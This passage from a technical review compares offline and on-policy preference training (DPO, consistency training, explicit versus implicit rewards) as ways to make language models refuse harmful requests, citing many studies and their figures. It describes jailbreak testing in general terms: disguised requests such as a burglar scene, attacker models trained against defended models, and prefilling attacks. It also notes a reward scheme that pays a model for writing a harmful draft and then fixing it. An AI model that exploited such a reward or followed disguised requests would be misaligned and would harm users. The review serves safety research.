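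A perfect draft followed by an equally good revision gets a reward of 2, while a draft that scores −1 followed by a perfect revision gets 20. Training can therefore reward the model for writing a harmful draft and then correcting it, which is dangerous if a user can read the draft.

### On-policy training from a clean prompt

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method that trains a model on responses it generates during training, without preference pairs or a reward model. The method relies on the model already refusing plain harmful requests. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher, and a second copy learns to respond to a disguised request as the teacher responds to the plain one.

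For example, the student receives the request for a scene in which a burglar explains how to open the front door, and generates a response. The teacher sees the plain lock-picking question and assigns a probability to every token that the student wrote. Training reduces the average of

log π_student(yₜ | disguised request, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(yₜ | plain request, earlier tokens)

If the student gives its first token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the difference in their natural log probabilities is 4.1, and training makes that token less likely. Once the student begins to refuse, these differences become small.

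In the offline alternative, the teacher answers the plain request in advance, and the student learns by supervised fine-tuning to give the same answer to the disguised request. Han and colleagues trained three models both ways on 100 HarmBench requests and their jailbroken versions, then tested them on 100 other requests.

Offline and on-policy training were about equally effective against a fixed set of jailbreaks. The attack success rate, initially between 32% and 38%, fell to at most 1% with on-policy training and at most 4% with offline training.

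The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. For Qwen3-4B, the attacker succeeded on about 12% of held-out requests against the offline version and 0% against the on-policy version. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4% and 1%. On gpt-oss-20b, the largest model in this test, the two methods gave similar protection, but the offline version refused far more harmless requests. The abstract gives the offline versions' average defence rate as 87%, but the detailed results imply about 95%, so the on-policy advantage is probably smaller than the abstract suggests.

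These results are more relevant to unfamiliar inputs than tests with fixed prompts, because the attacker could adapt to the finished model. But the two methods differed in more than timing. For each prompt, the offline method used one fixed response, while the on-policy method sampled between three and eight at every step. On the two Qwen models, the offline runs also used a learning rate at least ten times that of the on-policy runs.

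Offline training seems to have damaged gpt-oss-20b, because the model's accuracy fell below 10% on all three tests of general ability. With less aggressive offline training, the model might have kept more of that ability and refused fewer harmless requests. The on-policy version kept much more of its general ability, but comparing it with a damaged model exaggerates the benefit of training on fresh responses.

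Han and colleagues also tested whether models would warn about hazards the user had not mentioned, such as a toddler choking on whole cherry tomatoes. The training and test prompts came from different safety domains. On-policy training did better than supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and about as well on the third. The researchers did not compare their method with DPO, so the study supports on-policy training over offline imitation but not over offline preference training.

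### When a model's own pairs teach no refusals

DPO can also fail when the preference pairs come from the model itself. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. The second attempt, carried over from an earlier generation of the model, used pairs of the model's own outputs, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. They call this "on-policy", although the pairs appear to have stayed fixed during training.

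After 153 updates with β at 0.1, the implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its responses did not change even on training prompts. With so few test prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 19%, but even that would be a poor result for safety training.

A DPO margin has no upper limit, so the margin of 1.03 that Menezes and colleagues describe as perfect could still grow. At that margin, a pair still has a weight of 0.26, about half its initial value. The average implicit reward of the chosen responses was 0.85, so their log-probability had risen by 8.5, making them about 4,900 times as likely as before. The log-probability of the harmful responses had fallen by only about 1.8, leaving them roughly a sixth as likely.

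The refusals probably stayed rare because the starting model almost never produced them, as in ending C of the earlier worked example. The chosen responses gained probability, so likelihood displacement doesn't explain the failure. Longer training or a lower β might have changed the model's behaviour. Menezes and colleagues blame a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

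The attempt shows that a model won't necessarily learn from responses just because it wrote them. It doesn't show that self-generated pairs are worse than outside ones, because the first and third attempts used pairs from other sources (about 28,400 from one dataset in the third) and also failed. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, self-generated pairs failed for almost the opposite reason, since most of them contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples before generating their pairs, which may have given the reward model a better mixture of responses to choose from.

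Supervised fine-tuning on refusals succeeded where DPO had failed. Before this training, the second-generation Manacá model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful requests. After training on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful and general examples, it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

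## Reasons offered for the difference between offline and on-policy training

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training on a policy's own fresh responses tends to work better than training on a fixed dataset. Each implies that a particular change to offline training should narrow the gap. Most experiments testing these changes use summaries or general chat, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

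### Responses missing from the fixed dataset

One proposed reason is coverage. A fixed dataset omits most of the responses the policy will later produce, such as the burglar story in the earlier example.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this argument into a condition on the data. DPO and similar offline methods are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy could give. For methods that sample from the current policy, the data need to cover only the responses of policies close to the reference model, because a KL penalty keeps the policy near that model. Suppose training raises the probability of the burglar story from one in a million to one in ten. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty in RLHF subtracts about 1.15 from the story's score, while offline DPO subtracts nothing.

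Tang and colleagues tested whether missing responses fully explain why offline training lags behind online training, mainly using models with 770 million parameters. If they do, an offline learner given those responses should catch up. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 at their standard settings. Training a new copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the updates are identical. Training on them in random order keeps the same coverage, but the pairs no longer match the current policy.

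The shuffled pairs did little better than the original fixed dataset, except on general chat, where they came close to online training. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavier shuffling lowered it considerably. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that responses can be slightly out of date without losing their value.

Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap for the IPO loss at this model size, but it explains more in other conditions. When Tang and colleagues used a loss that imitates the better of two responses, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With IPO, increasing the policy's size from 770 million to 11 billion parameters brought the results from the shuffled pairs closer to those of online training on two of three tasks, while results from the original dataset improved more slowly. Coverage may therefore matter more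 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in many safety studies, although the larger models in this test were also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

Anthropic's harmlessness data was used for one of the four tasks in the main comparison. However, the tests of loss function and model size covered only three tasks, and the discussion of the shuffling test doesn't address harmlessness separately. All the tests measured win rates rather than how often responses were harmful.

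### Better responses in the fixed dataset

One proposed reason that offline training does worse is that weak models wrote the fixed data, so even the chosen responses are poor examples. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating new pairs with an online run's final policy, which had a very high win rate. The large preference model that stood in for human judgement ranked the responses in each pair. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far worse than the policy that generated them.

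This result also conflicts with the theory of offline training, which predicts that the trained policy will be somewhat better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data could contain any possible response.

A further comparison suggests that the new responses were too far from what the starting model would write. One dataset paired the starting model's responses with those of the online policy after 800 updates. It worked better than a dataset pairing the online policy's responses at 800 updates with its responses at 4,000, although the latter dataset contained better responses. Training on the original dataset also worked well, and the starting model had already trained on its responses.

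Quality may still matter among responses that are equally familiar to the model. These tests didn't count harmful responses either, but the safety study by Wang and colleagues had similar results. GPT-4o's responses were probably better than the models' own, but models trained with them as the chosen responses were far less safe than models trained on pairs of their own responses.

### Style as a shortcut

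Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the difference in style between GPT-4o, which wrote the chosen responses, and the policy, which wrote the rejected ones. If GPT-4o's responses always use headings and the policy's never do, the policy can satisfy the DPO loss by learning to write headings, without learning anything about safety. If this explanation is right, the training loss should fall quickly, a simple classifier should be able to tell chosen from rejected responses, and removing the differences in style should make the trained model safer.

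The first two predictions held in experiments that did use safety data. The DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, but fell gradually when both the chosen and rejected responses came from the model itself. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, scored almost all of GPT-4o's responses near 1 and the model's own near 0, but the scores overlapped for pairs from a single model.

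Wang and colleagues then compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate for all six models and seven kinds of pairs. They report that training on pairs of intermediate separability produced the safest models. They argue that models can learn shortcuts from pairs that are very easy to separate, and that very hard pairs give a weak or contradictory safety signal.

The pattern is weak evidence for a general rule, because the seven kinds of pairs also differ in who ranked them and how often the chosen response is safe. The two responses in a pair can be easy to tell apart because they differ in safety. This should be true of a refusal and a set of burglary instructions, yet the contrasting pairs in PiKacHHU made three models much safer.

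The third prediction failed. Wang and colleagues took pairs that set the dataset's chosen response against the model's own and tried to remove one difference at a time:

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Removed stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

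The 51% is for an unnamed model, but it matches only Llama-2-7B in the full results. With 100 test prompts, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so these tests could easily miss a modest effect. They would have shown a fall to the 10% that Llama-2-7B reached with its own pairs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model exploits some subtler cue. A simpler explanation is that many of PKU-SafeRLHF's chosen responses are harmful, and changing their length or format wouldn't make them safe. Repeating the controls on the GPT-4o pairs would avoid this problem and test the shortcut explanation better.

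### Ranking responses and writing them

Offline methods train a policy to rank two given responses, but a user needs it to write one. Tang and colleagues found little sign that skill at ranking carries over to writing. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed just below 50%, the level of guessing, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

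The two kinds of training use the same loss but reduce it in different ways. On-policy training works on responses that the policy is currently likely to give, so it can shift probability from worse responses to better ones. Because the pairs change as the policy does, the policy has little chance to learn to rank any fixed set accurately. Offline training made both responses in the original pairs less likely, especially the rejected ones, as in likelihood displacement. This improves ranking but does not determine what the policy will write instead.

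In theory, a perfectly trained policy would rank its own responses correctly, but none of the policies in the study, whether trained offline or on-policy, did so significantly better than chance.

In safety data, ranking accuracy was also a poor predictor of harmful responses in Kumar and colleagues' experiments and in the Manacá model.

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the first tokens of a response. A poor opening affects everything after it, but the first 20 tokens of a 400-token response supply only 5% of the terms in the implicit reward.

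Xiao and colleagues tested how early the difference in quality appears by cutting the responses in 1,000 general preference pairs at various points and having two models complete them. Completions of the chosen response scored higher than those of the rejected response, even when only a short opening was kept. The gap widened with longer openings, but at a slowing rate.

Prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives the opening more influence on training. For models trained on fixed data from other models, POET raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.9% to 24.7% for a Mistral-7B model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on pairs of its own responses, the rate rose only from 65.9% to 70.4%.

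The larger gains on outside data are consistent with a greater mismatch between ranking responses and writing them when models train on such data. But the models trained on outside data also started from a much lower level. On the instruct model, POET lowered the uncorrected win rate from 63.3% to 58.2% and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 36.3% to 29.1%. POET also stops a policy from using length to tell the responses apart, so some of its benefit may come from removing that shortcut.

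These results are for general chat, and the method could have a drawback in safety training. If the chosen response is a 15-token refusal and the rejected one is 300 tokens of instructions, POET keeps only the first 15 tokens of the instructions. The model might then refuse plain harmful requests more often but learn even less about how to stop once a harmful answer has begun, which would leave it open to prefilling attacks.

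### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

In on-policy training, an explicit reward model usually ranks the responses. If it identifies good responses more reliably than DPO's implicit reward does, the advantage of on-policy training may come from the ranking as well as from the fresh responses.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same preference data. They used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training sets, then measured how often each reward ranked pairs correctly. Averaged over the nine combinations, in-domain accuracy was 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit one. On pairs from five other datasets, it was 63.5% and 66.3%. They report that the implicit reward did worse by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Because the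 explicit reward also lost about 10 points on unfamiliar data, most of the implicit reward's 13-point drop has nothing to do with its being implicit.

The study includes a small safety test for Gemma-2B, which measures how often each reward ranks the safer response higher:

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | 50.5% | 52.4% |
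| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 33.3% | 37.7% |

The explicit reward did better than the implicit one each time, by 2 to 6 points, but the choice of training data mattered far more. Both rewards performed worse than guessing after training on Chatbot Arena, where people may prefer an answer to a refusal.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether better ranking produces a better policy. After one round of offline DPO, Gemma-2B had a win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. They then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on the model's own responses, which raised the win rate to 13.9% when the explicit reward ranked the responses and 11.1% when the implicit reward did. Both versions used fresh responses, so the ranker accounts for most of the difference in gain. The test covered general instructions on one small model.

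### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

An explicit reward model computes a single score from the hidden embedding at the end of a response, whereas the implicit reward is calculated from the probability of each token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this small difference makes the implicit reward depend more on exact wording.

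Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" 40% of the time, "No" 40% and "Sure" 20%. Training it to prefer "Sorry" over "Sure" might raise the score of "Sorry" by 1 and lower the score of "Sure" by 1. The probability of "Sorry" then rises to 70%, while "Sure" falls to 5% and "No" falls to 26%. The implicit reward of "No" therefore falls, even though "No" is also a refusal. An explicit reward model would give "No" a higher score if the hidden embedding of "No" resembled that of "Sorry" more than that of "Sure".

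Razin and colleagues analysed one-token responses, assuming that training leaves the hidden embeddings unchanged. They proved that if neither token in a test pair appeared in the training responses, the implicit reward ranks the pair no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank the pair correctly if the embeddings reflect the tokens' meaning.

They then trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using only four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases not seen in training, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, meaning it almost always ranked disagreement higher. Real preference datasets contain far more varied wording, so this experiment exaggerates the problem.

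In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat. The explicit reward did better than the implicit reward when they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. When the test pairs came from mathematics or code instead, the implicit reward did as well or better. Lin and colleagues had found that the implicit reward did worse when the prompts changed from forum posts to news articles, so a change of topic doesn't always affect the comparison the same way.

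None of these experiments measured refusals. If the mechanism holds for safety pairs, DPO should have more trouble with new wordings of a harmful answer than with a new topic. In DPO the implicit reward also determines what the policy writes, so if training doesn't raise the reward for a reworded refusal, it doesn't make the policy more likely to write that refusal.

### Checking and writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to the fact that checking a response is often easier than writing one. The data may therefore be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. On-policy training can then use the reward model to guide its search for a policy. If this is right, on-policy training should have a large advantage on tasks where good responses are hard to write but easy to recognise, and a small one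 elsewhere.

Razin and colleagues dispute the related claim that implicit rewards rank responses badly because the same model must also learn to generate them. They prove that a model can learn to rank well without learning to generate correct responses. A policy can rank all correct responses above all incorrect ones by a margin of δ while making the correct ones at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If correct responses started with a probability of one in a trillion, they would still almost never appear.

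Their experiment used a puzzle in which the model must find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. After training, Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but the model produced no correct routes.

The result counts against the idea that an implicit reward ranks answers badly because the same model must also write them. In one respect, though, it supports the broader argument about checking and writing, since offline training produced a model that could check answers almost perfectly but couldn't write a correct one. Further training on the policy's own attempts might help in that situation, but it would need some correct attempts to reinforce.

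### Adding the reward model to offline training

If offline training falls short because it lacks a reward model, adding that model's judgements should improve it even without fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this on HH-RLHF in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled the pairs with a large reward model in place of human judgement, then trained an explicit preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting model and on the same data. The explicit model was better than the DPO policy at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

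It also gave more accurate probabilities, but that comparison may be unfair because Zhang and colleagues leave β out of the implicit probability, which makes it look overconfident. A difference of 10 between the two log-ratios implies a 73% chance that the first response wins if β is included at 0.1, but more than 99.99% if it is left out. The test of picking the best and worst responses doesn't have this problem, because β doesn't affect their order.

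Their method, distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O), keeps the fixed pairs but changes the target. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen response as certain to win. DP3O mixes that certainty with p, the explicit model's estimate of the probability that it wins:

target = α + (1 − α) × p

If p is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The margin then has a finite best value of about 1.7.

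The table gives average win rates for Pythia-2.8B, with and without random errors added to the preference labels:

| Method | No added errors | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training time, no added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but when no errors were added to the labels, it closed only about half of the gap between ordinary and iterative DPO. The other half may come from iterative DPO's fresh responses. Finite targets alone don't explain DP3O's gain, because two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO on the original labels. Replacing DP3O's explicit preference model with an implicit one also lowered the results.

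The columns with errors show the risk of relying on a ranker. With 45% of labels reversed, the preference model learned little, and iterative DPO made the policy much worse by repeatedly training it on the preference model's mistakes. A safety judge that often mistakes harmful responses for safe ones could do similar damage.

HH-RLHF includes harmlessness data, but this experiment scored responses with a general reward model and didn't report harmful responses separately. The experiment therefore supports the explanation for preference training in general, but doesn't show that DP3O would make a model safer.

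### The model's stage of training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether fresh responses help depends on the starting model, whereas the explanations so far assume that they usually do. They trained several models with DPO on either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback or pairs sampled from the model at the start of the round. PairRM, the general reward model from the earlier refusal experiment, ranked the responses in both kinds of pair.

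To predict which would work better, they had PairRM compare the model's own responses with the fixed ones. The second column gives the share of these comparisons that the model's own responses won. The last two columns give the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate after one round.

| Starting point | Own responses preferred | Gain from fixed pairs | Gain from own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
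| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on fixed pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on its own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the first, a model has learned little about what people prefer, and it learns more from other models' diverse responses than from its own poor ones. In the second, it already gives some good responses and benefits more from high-quality examples, including its own. They place the boundary where PairRM ranks the model's own responses higher half of the time.

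The rule picked the better source for 14 of the 15 starting points in Sun and colleagues' DPO experiments. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, where fixed pairs still worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's own pairs. But the rule already compares quality, so the exception suggests that the measure is unreliable near the boundary. Several of the correct predictions also involved differences of less than one point.

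To separate the effect of response quality from that of who wrote the responses, one experiment trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were better than the fixed ones but less varied. In the first stage, the Llama pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the fixed pairs. In the second stage, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for another round on the fixed pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own pairs. Good responses from another model can therefore help once a policy has had some preference training, though Zephyr's own responses helped more.

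This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that high-quality responses do little to improve a policy that is still unlikely to write them. But it suggests that the policy can become more likely to write them as training continues.

These tests used no safety data, and the safety studies only partly fit the stage account. The account correctly predicts that the Manacá model, which almost never refused, would learn little from pairs of its own outputs, but DPO on outside pairs also failed. The models in the earlier refusal experiment should have been in the second stage, yet training on their own pairs, most of which contained two refusals, made them less safe. For safety, a model's stage seems less informative than whether its responses give the ranker both a safe and an unsafe option.

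### Explanations that agree and explanations that conflict

The shortcut and implicit-reward explanations are compatible. A policy that learns from exact wording will readily use stylistic differences between two models, and can then rank its training pairs correctly while still writing harmful responses.

Two experiments suggest that neither an explicit reward model nor fresh responses are enough on their own. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, an explicit preference model had ranked every saved pair, yet offline training on those pairs hardly improved. In Lin and colleagues' iterative experiment, fresh responses helped much less when the implicit reward ranked them. A good ranker may be most useful when it judges responses that the policy is currently likely to give, which would explain both results. The studies differ in their models, losses and tests, so this remains a hypothesis.

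An experiment on harmful prompts could test it. After one round of DPO on public safety pairs, the model would continue training on its own responses, either sampled once or refreshed regularly. Either the implicit reward or an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would rank them. The explanations predict different results relative to responses sampled once and ranked by the implicit reward:

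| Source of the on-policy advantage | Sampled once, explicit ranker | Refreshed, implicit ranker |
|---|---|---|
| The explicit reward model | Large gain | Little gain |
| The fresh responses | Little gain | Large gain |
| The two in combination | Little gain | Little gain |

If the combination matters, only refreshed responses with an explicit ranker should bring a large gain.

The shortcut and stage explanations lead to different predictions about training on responses from other models. Under the stage explanation, a model that rarely refuses should gain most from pairs of such responses. Under the shortcut explanation, pairing another model's response with the model's own should work badly at any stage, because the two can be told apart by style. Running Wang and colleagues' recipes on the same model before and after supervised training on refusals would test which prediction holds. The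 responses from other models would need safety labels, so that harmful chosen responses couldn't cause the same failure.

If the argument about checking and writing is right, fresh responses should bring only a small advantage on plainly harmful requests, because a refusal is easy to write once a model has detected the harm. They should help more when a safe answer takes skill to write, as when someone asks about mixing medicines and needs both a warning and useful advice. In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the advantage of online training was smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness or summaries. But it was also small for general chat, where good responses are not obviously easier to write.
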